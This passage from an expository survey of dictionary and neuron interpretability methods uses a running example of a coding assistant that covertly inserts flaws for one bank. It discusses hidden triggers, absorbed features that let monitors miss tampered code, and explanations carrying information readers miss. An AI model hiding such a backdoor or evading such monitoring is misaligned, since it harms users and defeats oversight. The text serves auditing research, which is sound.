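Researchers usually compute these scores on text similar to the dictionary's training text, but an auditor may be most concerned about unusual requests. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric reason why dictionaries do worse on unfamiliar text. Activations tend to concentrate in a limited set of directions, as if most of the points in a room lay close to one flat sheet. A dictionary learns the directions of that sheet. When the text changes, for example to another language, the sheet can tilt. If an activation points 30 degrees out of the old sheet, a dictionary confined to that sheet can recover at most 75 percent of the activation's squared length.

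Their repair rotates the dictionary's directions to match the new sheet, then adjusts them to fit the new activations. In their tests on several models, it preserved the features' effects on the output at least as well as retraining the dictionary on the new text. It needs a sample of the new activations, but no labelled examples. An auditor can collect such a sample for Korean or legal documents, but not for a trigger that nobody knows about. The repair leaves the features' strengths unchanged but doesn't guarantee that their meanings stay the same, so somebody would have to check the old labels again.

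*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that ordinary training may encourage shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar data. Random masking during training made the features more distinct and more useful for probes, but the features explained less of the variance. Developers who choose between sparse autoencoders by variance explained might therefore reject the more robust one.

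Image models provide some evidence in the other direction. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that dictionary features classified unfamiliar kinds of images more accurately than the model's original activations. This is encouraging for building classifiers, but a dictionary could have enough features to sort images well and still lack many of the model's other concepts.

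### Running only the understood part

If researchers cannot explain all of a model, perhaps developers could switch off the unexplained part. In response to Nanda's 2025 essay, one reader suggested that people who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part, so that any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1 percent would have no effect. In the coding assistant, if the flaw depended on a feature missing from the dictionary, replacing the activations with ones rebuilt from the dictionary might remove both the feature and the flaw.

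An advantage of the proposal is that nobody would have to find the dangerous feature first, but it could make the model perform much worse. Rebuilding activations from OpenAI's dictionary at a single layer considerably reduced GPT-4's performance. Developers would have to rebuild them throughout the model, because an unexplained computation could otherwise continue in the layers left unchanged.

Nanda disagreed with the proposal's idea of what counts as understood. A sparse autoencoder passes on the exact strength of every active feature, and these numbers could carry information missing from the labels. For example, a feature labelled "source code" might have a strength of 3.0 for most customers and 3.1 for the bank. The label fits both cases, but the rebuilt activations preserve the difference, and a later layer could use it as the trigger. The developer would then have kept the flaw while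 believing that only understood features were running. Nanda accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this problem, but he doubted that anyone could meet it in practice.

Even plain English can carry information that its readers don't notice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The pairs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. The descriptions often contain false claims, and a person reading them may miss information that the second model uses.

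*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two such pairs on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, to test how false the descriptions could be. One pair started with Claude's best descriptions of the text, and the other with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end of training, 99.3 percent of the second pair's claims were still implausible, but it explained 68 percent of the variance, almost as much as the first pair's 70 percent. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. Or the false claims may have varied with the text in a pattern that the model that rebuilt the activation learned to decode. In either case, a good reconstruction did not mean that a reader could trust the description.

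A stricter definition would require developers to discard the exact strengths and keep only what they can infer from the labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They replaced the layer's MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Software wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. Another language model was then given each label and a passage of text, and estimated how strongly the feature should be active. Paulo and Belrose adjusted these estimates so that each feature was active about as often as it really was, then fed them into the model in place of the true strengths.

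Inserting the transcoder with its true strengths reduced the model to the level of a version trained on 25 percent of the data. With strengths estimated from the labels, the model fell to the level of a version trained on 10 to 15 percent, which was about as bad as replacing the MLP's output with zeros. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

The main problem was that the labels were too broad. Even if the estimates were right for 99 percent of the features that should be inactive, they would turn on more than 300 features per token by mistake, about ten times as many as should be active. They were actually right for about 80 percent, which means more than 6,000 mistakes per token. Adjusting the estimates removed many of these errors but also switched off features that should have been active.

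Longer and more precise labels might work better, and the experiment used a very small model. The version based on labels also performed somewhat better than the zeroed version when the researchers corrected the estimated strengths using the true distribution, which they could not have known from the labels. With labels like these, though, developers who want to run only what they understand can either keep the exact strengths and risk keeping a hidden trigger, or rely on the labels and lose most of what the layer does.

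## Whether models have a definite set of features to list

A catalogue of a model's features can be complete only if there is a fact about what belongs in it. Chemists can check a table of the elements for gaps because each element has a different number of protons. A list of the colours in a rainbow can't be checked this way, since people can divide the same band of light into six colours or sixty. If features are like elements, researchers only have to find the missing ones, but if they are like colours, somebody has to decide how finely to divide them before a catalogue can be called complete. Barez and colleagues count this "ontology question" among the field's open problems.

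In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a definite set of features canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if no other set does equally well, and atomic if none of its features breaks down into simpler ones. Much of the evidence on whether models have a canonical set comes from training several dictionaries on the same model and comparing them.

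### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary, some features divide into several, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an early example from Bricken's group, whose small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three features covered the same text: one responded to letters, one to digits and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) presented feature splitting as an advantage and compared the number of features to a "knob" that adjusts the resolution of the picture. A few features give a coarse view that is easy to understand, while many show subtle properties.

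No single level of detail is correct for a dictionary of a model's features. A coarse dictionary for a coding assistant might have one feature for insecure code, and a finer one might have separate features for unsafe database queries, missing password checks and outdated encryption. Both could be accurate, and neither would show how many kinds of insecure code the model distinguishes.

Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Six features would describe it fully, but a larger dictionary may list all nine combinations, such as "blue square", because the sparsity penalty favours a lower total feature strength. If the directions for blue and square have length 1 and are at right angles, separate features need a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can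 rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Both versions rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the combined feature, even though the network works with colour and shape separately. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five properties with ten possible values each need 50 basic features but allow 100,000 combinations.

Using fewer active features can also make a general feature miss some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the direction for "lion" includes the part for the initial L, the dictionary can rebuild the word with that feature alone and leave the general one at zero. The general feature is then active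 on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion".

An auditor might never notice such a hole. Suppose the coding assistant's dictionary had a general feature for insecure code and a specific one for flawed code written for the bank. The specific feature could absorb the general one, so that the general feature didn't activate on the bank's flawed code. The auditor could monitor the general feature, see it respond correctly to every known kind of flaw, and still miss the tampered programs. The model would still represent that code as insecure, but only the specific feature would show it.

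### Whether larger dictionaries reach basic units

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to a canonical set of features. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and also used two existing dictionaries for Gemma 2. They then inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, which was now included twice.

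They could not try every combination, so they classified the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a GPT-2 feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees). For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest features in the 768-feature dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On average, adding the new features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

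Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller ones at once, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To find out whether such features had simpler parts, the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It learned to rebuild each direction from about four parts in a shared list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities.

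Given the parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, identified the original feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. The parts also resembled the features that an ordinary dictionary of about the same size learns directly from the activations. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic.

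This is good evidence against treating a large dictionary's entries as basic units. It is weaker evidence that "Einstein" is just a combination of parts, because the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions. The rest might be specific to Einstein. The experiments also covered only two fairly small models and no dictionary as large as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

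### How far two training runs agree

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If training uncovers features that are really in the model, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the seed. An algorithm matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

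Two dictionaries trained on Pythia shared only 42 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, shared 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35 percent of a typical dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages. The least frequently active features were generally the ones missing from other runs, although some unmatched features were quite common. An auditor looking for a rare trigger is therefore searching among the features least likely to appear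 in more than one run.

How much dictionaries agree depends on how they are trained. Dictionaries trained with the older ReLU design and its sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k dictionaries. Earlier studies found that small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90 percent of their features. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a full list of what the model uses.

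A model could have a definite list of features even if each run finds a different part of it, provided some features are easy to find and a great many are very hard. Researchers would then need an enormous number of runs to collect the whole list. Random sampling alone would not explain the results. If each run found a random 42 percent of the true features, any two runs would share 42 percent, but a feature found in one run would have only about a 1 percent chance of being absent from all eight others (0.58 to the eighth power), far below the observed 35 percent.

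Runs can also disagree even when a definite list exists. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, used toy models and artificial data whose true features they knew. They counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary was similar enough to it. At the standard threshold, 55 percent of the features changed between recovered and not recovered across three seeds. Yet the average similarity between each true feature and its closest match moved by no more than 0.0054 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who checked only the average would think the method was highly reproducible, even though whether it recovered a particular feature depended heavily on chance.

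Tajfar and Tajfar also tried to guarantee individual findings mathematically, by comparing a feature's margin above the matching threshold with how far the dictionary has moved. Suppose a true feature's closest match has a similarity of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.87, which leaves a margin of 0.08. If the matching direction, scaled to length 1, moves by no more than 0.08 in a new dictionary, the similarity cannot drop below the threshold. But independently trained dictionaries differ by much more. Even two directions with a similarity of 0.7, which Paulo and Belrose would count as a match, are about 0.77 apart.

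The guarantees were never wrong, but they could not certify any feature non-trivially across independently trained dictionaries, or even between two saved stages of the same training run. A guarantee has to allow for the worst case, so some features may have carried over without being certified. The experiments also used small dictionaries and no real language models. But they do show that low agreement between runs can come from the method alone, so it cannot settle whether a model has definite features.

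Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to one answer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that common interpretability questions may not have identifiable answers, which would help explain why the answers vary so much. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. A catalogue of features built this way would report how often each feature reappears in new runs, which an auditor could use even if nobody knew whether the model had a definite set of features.

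### Features that form curves and planes

Comparisons between dictionaries usually treat a feature as one direction with one strength, but some concepts may need more than one number. The days of the week repeat, so a model could place them around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. To find the day two days after Saturday, it could turn 103 degrees to Monday. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a cycle in GPT-2, where a cluster of dictionary features produced reconstructions for weekday names that formed a loop.

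A circle lies in a plane, and a list of single directions can cover it only in pieces. Suppose a dictionary spaces n features evenly around the circle and uses just the nearest one for each point. A point halfway between two features is then 180/n degrees from the nearest, and the dictionary misses this share of its squared length:

missing share = sin²(180°/n)

The dictionary misses up to 50 percent with 4 features, up to 15 percent with 8, and less than 2 percent with 24. The circle has no true number of features, because the number depends on how much error the researcher accepts. Two training runs could also divide the circle at different points and do equally well. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this could happen if models have features that no set of single directions can capture.

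Even a dictionary with one accurate feature for each day would leave out the order of the days. This could matter to an auditor if a model also stored dates as positions along a curve. A trigger such as "any date from 2024 onwards" would then be a section of the curve and might have no entry of its own. A model with curved features could still have a definite list of features, but the list would have to include whole circles or planes as well as directions. One loop in GPT-2 is not enough to show how common curved features are in larger models.

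### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid some of these difficulties because they are already part of the model. Their number doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of dictionary size, and two researchers who study the same model will have the same neurons. Interpretability researchers turned away from neurons mainly because so many seemed polysemantic, and superposition was the leading explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible explanations, such as that a model could have perfectly separate features that don't line up with its neurons, or that it could represent some concepts nonlinearly.

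In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranking ones and set the rest to their average values. They then scored the result with this formula, where m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one:

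faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the whole model − m with everything averaged)

If the right verb leads the wrong one by 5 points in the whole model, by 4.9 with the circuit alone, and by 0 with everything averaged, the circuit scores 0.98. The researchers also averaged out the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the lead disappeared.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, which is about the number of sparse autoencoder features needed for the same task. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse partly because they used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' own values were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output. On a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represented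 steps such as going from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

This shows that researchers can trace some behaviour without a dictionary, and so avoid the error a dictionary introduces. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron that helps choose verbs could do something quite different when the model processes a computer program.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by which passages activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects look unrelated, but the neuron adds the name John in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper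 and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions, which this figure doesn't measure. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

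*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, makes the boldest version of the case. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Some of the evidence comes from Inception v1, the network with the neuron for cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with modern improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, whereas superposition would predict that they mix unrelated things.

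Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things too. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

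For language models, the essay gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They refer to neuron poles, because a neuron in such a model can output positive or negative numbers and the two signs can have different jobs:

- About 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7 percent have two related jobs.
- About 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

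These figures are far more favourable than earlier ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The essay's summary gives no separate percentages for these larger models.

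Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on where researchers set their thresholds. If they include weak activations, neurons respond to more things. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to people associated with him and to the hats his supporters wear. Researchers must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata considers the exact figure unimportant and included it partly because early readers wanted a rough number. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and works for a company that would benefit if models turned out to be easy to interpret, so independent tests are important.

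### Tests of the case for neurons and replies to it

In November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

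They also accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and they group the activations of such neurons into what they call modes. *NeuronScope (2026)*, a separate project that tested three open models, similarly divides a neuron's activations into distinct patterns and describes each one. This brings back part of the problem with dictionaries because, although the list of neurons is fixed, the list of modes depends on how finely the researchers divide the activations.

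*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous group's reply to Goodfire, points out that the companion paper's figures on how few neurons matter all came from one model. The group ran a similar test on 23 open models with up to 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons had to be kept on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

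Those figures show that a model could have perfectly clear neurons and still be very hard to follow, because explaining a single token might involve hundreds of thousands of them. The figures do not test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job. The group plans to test that next. It also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent clarity came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. It did not run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

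In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results came from, and whether they would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An auditor would want to know this too, because a hidden flaw is least likely to appear on ordinary text. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by reading the prompt.

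Older evidence also counts against using neurons as the list of features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and found that principal components (the directions along which its activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. This fits Cammarata's view that old architectures were messy, so it is weak evidence about modern language models. But even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a list of MLP neurons would not cover all the parts of a transformer, because attention modules also add to the residual stream.

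### One true list or one that is good enough

Many audits may not need a definite list of features. Two different lists can both be accurate and useful for different questions, like maps of a city's roads and its water pipes. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Neurons can also be useful without being the model's true units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

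Suppose the auditor suspects that the coding assistant inserts flaws for the bank. A list of features is good enough here if some entry or group of entries separates the tampered programs from the clean ones. The auditor could check the result with a second dictionary trained from another seed, and with the neurons themselves. If the result held up, it would matter little whether the first dictionary had one feature for insecure code or twenty.

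An auditor who wants to rule out dangers that nobody has named has no such test for choosing a list of features. A dictionary can express New York City without having an entry for it. Similarly, a coarse dictionary could express the flaw written for the bank by combining separate entries for the bank, code and security flaws, and none of those entries would look suspicious.

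## Accuracy: whether a label is right and whether the model uses the feature

Suppose the auditor of the coding assistant does find an entry labelled "insecure code". The label may be wrong because the feature responds to something else, such as old programming manuals. The feature may respond to insecure code but miss many cases. Or it may respond to every case and nothing else, yet have no effect on what the assistant writes. Researchers use different tests for these errors, and a feature can pass one test and fail another.

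### How software writes and scores labels

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces an open-source system for labelling features. The system runs the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. It then shows another language model 40 short passages for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asks what they have in common. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

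To score a label, the system gives a language model the label and a set of new passages. In a detection test, the model judges which passages activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the right ones are marked. The two tests catch different mistakes. If a feature is active on the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, the label "the word bank" could do well at fuzzing but worse at detection, because the model would also select passages about money.

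A label's measured accuracy also depends on which passages are used to write and test it. Imagine a feature that is most active on phishing emails but weakly active on any message with a deadline. A model shown only the strongest examples will label it "phishing", and that label will score perfectly on a test that uses only strong examples. Paulo and colleagues found this problem in real dictionaries. Labels based on the strongest passages were concise and good at ruling out inactive passages, but they became less accurate as activations grew weaker. Labels based on passages of all activation strengths covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

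*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter test. The test includes passages from every quarter of a feature's range of activation strengths, plus hard cases in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. For example, the label "phishing" might have to distinguish its feature from a neighbouring one for advertising emails.

Automatic labels can be plainly wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose public label was web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label never activated the feature, which responded to the programming language Dart.

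A low score may reflect a problem with the dictionary rather than the label, because some features are active on passages with nothing in common (*DECODE*, 2026). Scores can also look more reliable than they are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard label test five times on one dictionary, and the average score of 0.839 barely changed between runs, but every run followed the same procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text, the sample of passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. These choices affected the scores more than differences between dictionaries did, though those differences are what the scores are supposed to measure. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns people who rely on such scores for safety claims that shortcuts in the test data can inflate them.

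### Precision and recall

A feature with a good label can still be a poor detector. Suppose an auditor tests a "deceit" feature on 1,000 texts, 50 of which are about deceit:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About deceit | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not about deceit | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches:

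precision = 30 / 90 = one third

recall = 30 / 50 = 60 percent

Two out of three alarms are false, and the feature misses 20 of the 50 texts the auditor wants to find. Overall accuracy would hide both problems. The feature classifies 920 of the 1,000 texts correctly, or 92 percent, but a feature that was never active would classify 950 correctly, or 95 percent.

The usual label tests are better at revealing low precision than low recall. They measure how well a label predicts which passages are active, using equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In the example above, the label "deceit" would correctly classify about a third of the active passages and 98 percent of the inactive ones. Its score would be about 66 percent, low enough to make researchers suspicious.

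Now suppose the feature is active on only 10 of the 50 passages about deceit, and on nothing else. It misses four in five of them, but the label is right about all the active passages and 96 percent of the inactive ones, so the label scores 98 percent. The missed passages hardly affect the score because they are a small share of the inactive ones.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured something close to recall without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer.

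The new texts don't seem to have caused the failures. When people compared 62 of the failed texts with passages that activated the feature, they rated 79 percent of the texts indistinguishable, compared with 83 percent for passages that did activate it. The 82 features are only about 6 percent of the well-labelled ones, but the researchers had to exclude nearly four-fifths of their original sample, including features too rare to test, which may be the ones an auditor needs. Average recall also fell as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries, which cover more concepts, may have less reliable entries.

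A feature can have high recall on one kind of text and still miss the same concept in another. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for mentions of living rooms that worked almost perfectly in English but did not activate on the French phrase. An auditor who tested an "insecure code" feature only on Python programs would not know whether it worked on other languages.

### Dictionary features compared with probes

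If dictionary features match the concepts a model uses, they should make good detectors, particularly on unfamiliar text. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some requests only looked harmful, such as one that asked the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

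They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An ordinary probe trained on the activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single dictionary feature did much worse and could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted those examples but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap between its features and the probe.

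Part of the reason is that the dictionary loses information. A probe trained on activations rebuilt from the dictionary scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests than one trained on the real activations. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from flaws in the dictionary. The model might not treat harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it. Either way, an auditor who relied on the dictionary would have had a poor detector of harmful intent, an obvious safety concern. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not consider them useless.

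Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which suggests the earlier result was not due to one task being unusually hard for dictionaries. They tested conditions in which dictionary features might help, such as very few training examples, many wrong answers in the training data, or unfamiliar test text. Adding probes built from dictionary features to a researcher's existing methods did not consistently improve results. In direct comparisons, these probes did better on only 2.2 percent of tasks.

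The result also depended on whether both kinds of probe could use the same text. Dictionary probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6 percent of 60 tasks when only the dictionary probes could use the whole passage instead of just its last token. This fell to 8.7 percent when both could.

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that these experiments test the wrong thing, because a dictionary, unlike a probe, may reveal something nobody expected. In their own experiment, Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks was unexpectedly good at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless training examples included questions. They removed this flaw from the data, which probably helped the ordinary probes too.

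Kantamneni and colleagues likewise used dictionary features to find wrong answers in a well-known collection of grammar examples. They later found the same errors with an ordinary probe, so the dictionary was not essential, although it led them to the errors first. Such discoveries don't depend on the dictionary being accurate, because people can check the examples themselves. However, these cases revealed flaws in datasets, and finding a model's hidden behaviour may be harder. If a dictionary turns up nothing unexpected, that is weak evidence that nothing is there, because its recall on known concepts is low.

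### Scores that random features also achieve

Researchers can check a test of features by applying it to features that should be meaningless, to see whether they score lower than meaningful ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers and trained dictionaries on the randomized models. These models had learned nothing about language, but in many cases their features got label scores similar to those of features from trained models.

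The likely reason is that even a random network passes on some of the structure of its input. The word "return" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so a dictionary can learn a feature for it, and software can label that feature correctly. When the researchers gave each word a new random list every time it appeared, label scores fell almost to chance. The label scores also failed to reflect a difference between the random and trained models. Features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those of the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

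Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised the dictionary. Their partly random version, which explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, also came close to it on three further tests:

| Test | Partly random dictionary | Ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

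The editing test changes features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan, and then checks that it still says Parisians speak French. Nearly random features do surprisingly well on this test, but training could still move each direction by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn something. When the directions were fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for an ordinary dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

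Chanin found a stranger fault in two other tests from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing dictionaries. At some settings, a dictionary's score fell as training continued, which would mean that an untrained dictionary was better than a trained one.

### Whether the model uses a feature

A feature can track a concept without affecting the model's output, so researchers test its role by steering or ablating it. The feature's label may not help them predict the result. For example, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 write words connected with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared labels at several layers of a model and found that descriptions of what activates a feature were most reliable at the earliest layer, but the link between a feature's inputs and its effects was clearest at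 a much later one.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests how well dictionary features control a model by comparing them with features built from known concepts. It uses a task that earlier researchers had studied in detail in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The facts that matter are who receives the drink, who gives it, and which name comes first.

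They built a direction for each possible value of these facts. For "Mary receives", they averaged the activations over all sentences in which Mary is the receiver and subtracted the average over all sentences. Adding the three relevant directions to the overall average gives a reconstruction of the activations for any sentence. They then ran three kinds of test:

- They replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, to see whether it was sufficient for the task.
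- They removed the reconstruction and kept only the average and the leftover error, to see whether it was necessary.
- They exchanged one name's direction for another, to see whether the model's answer changed as expected.

The directions built from known concepts passed all three tests. Some sparse autoencoders trained on sentences from this task could edit the names about as well as those directions. Dictionaries trained on general text also contained interpretable features for the task. These results are good evidence that dictionary features can affect a model's behaviour in predictable ways. However, the experiment used a small model and a simple task, and the researchers already knew which facts mattered. Somebody would have to do similar work for each new task.

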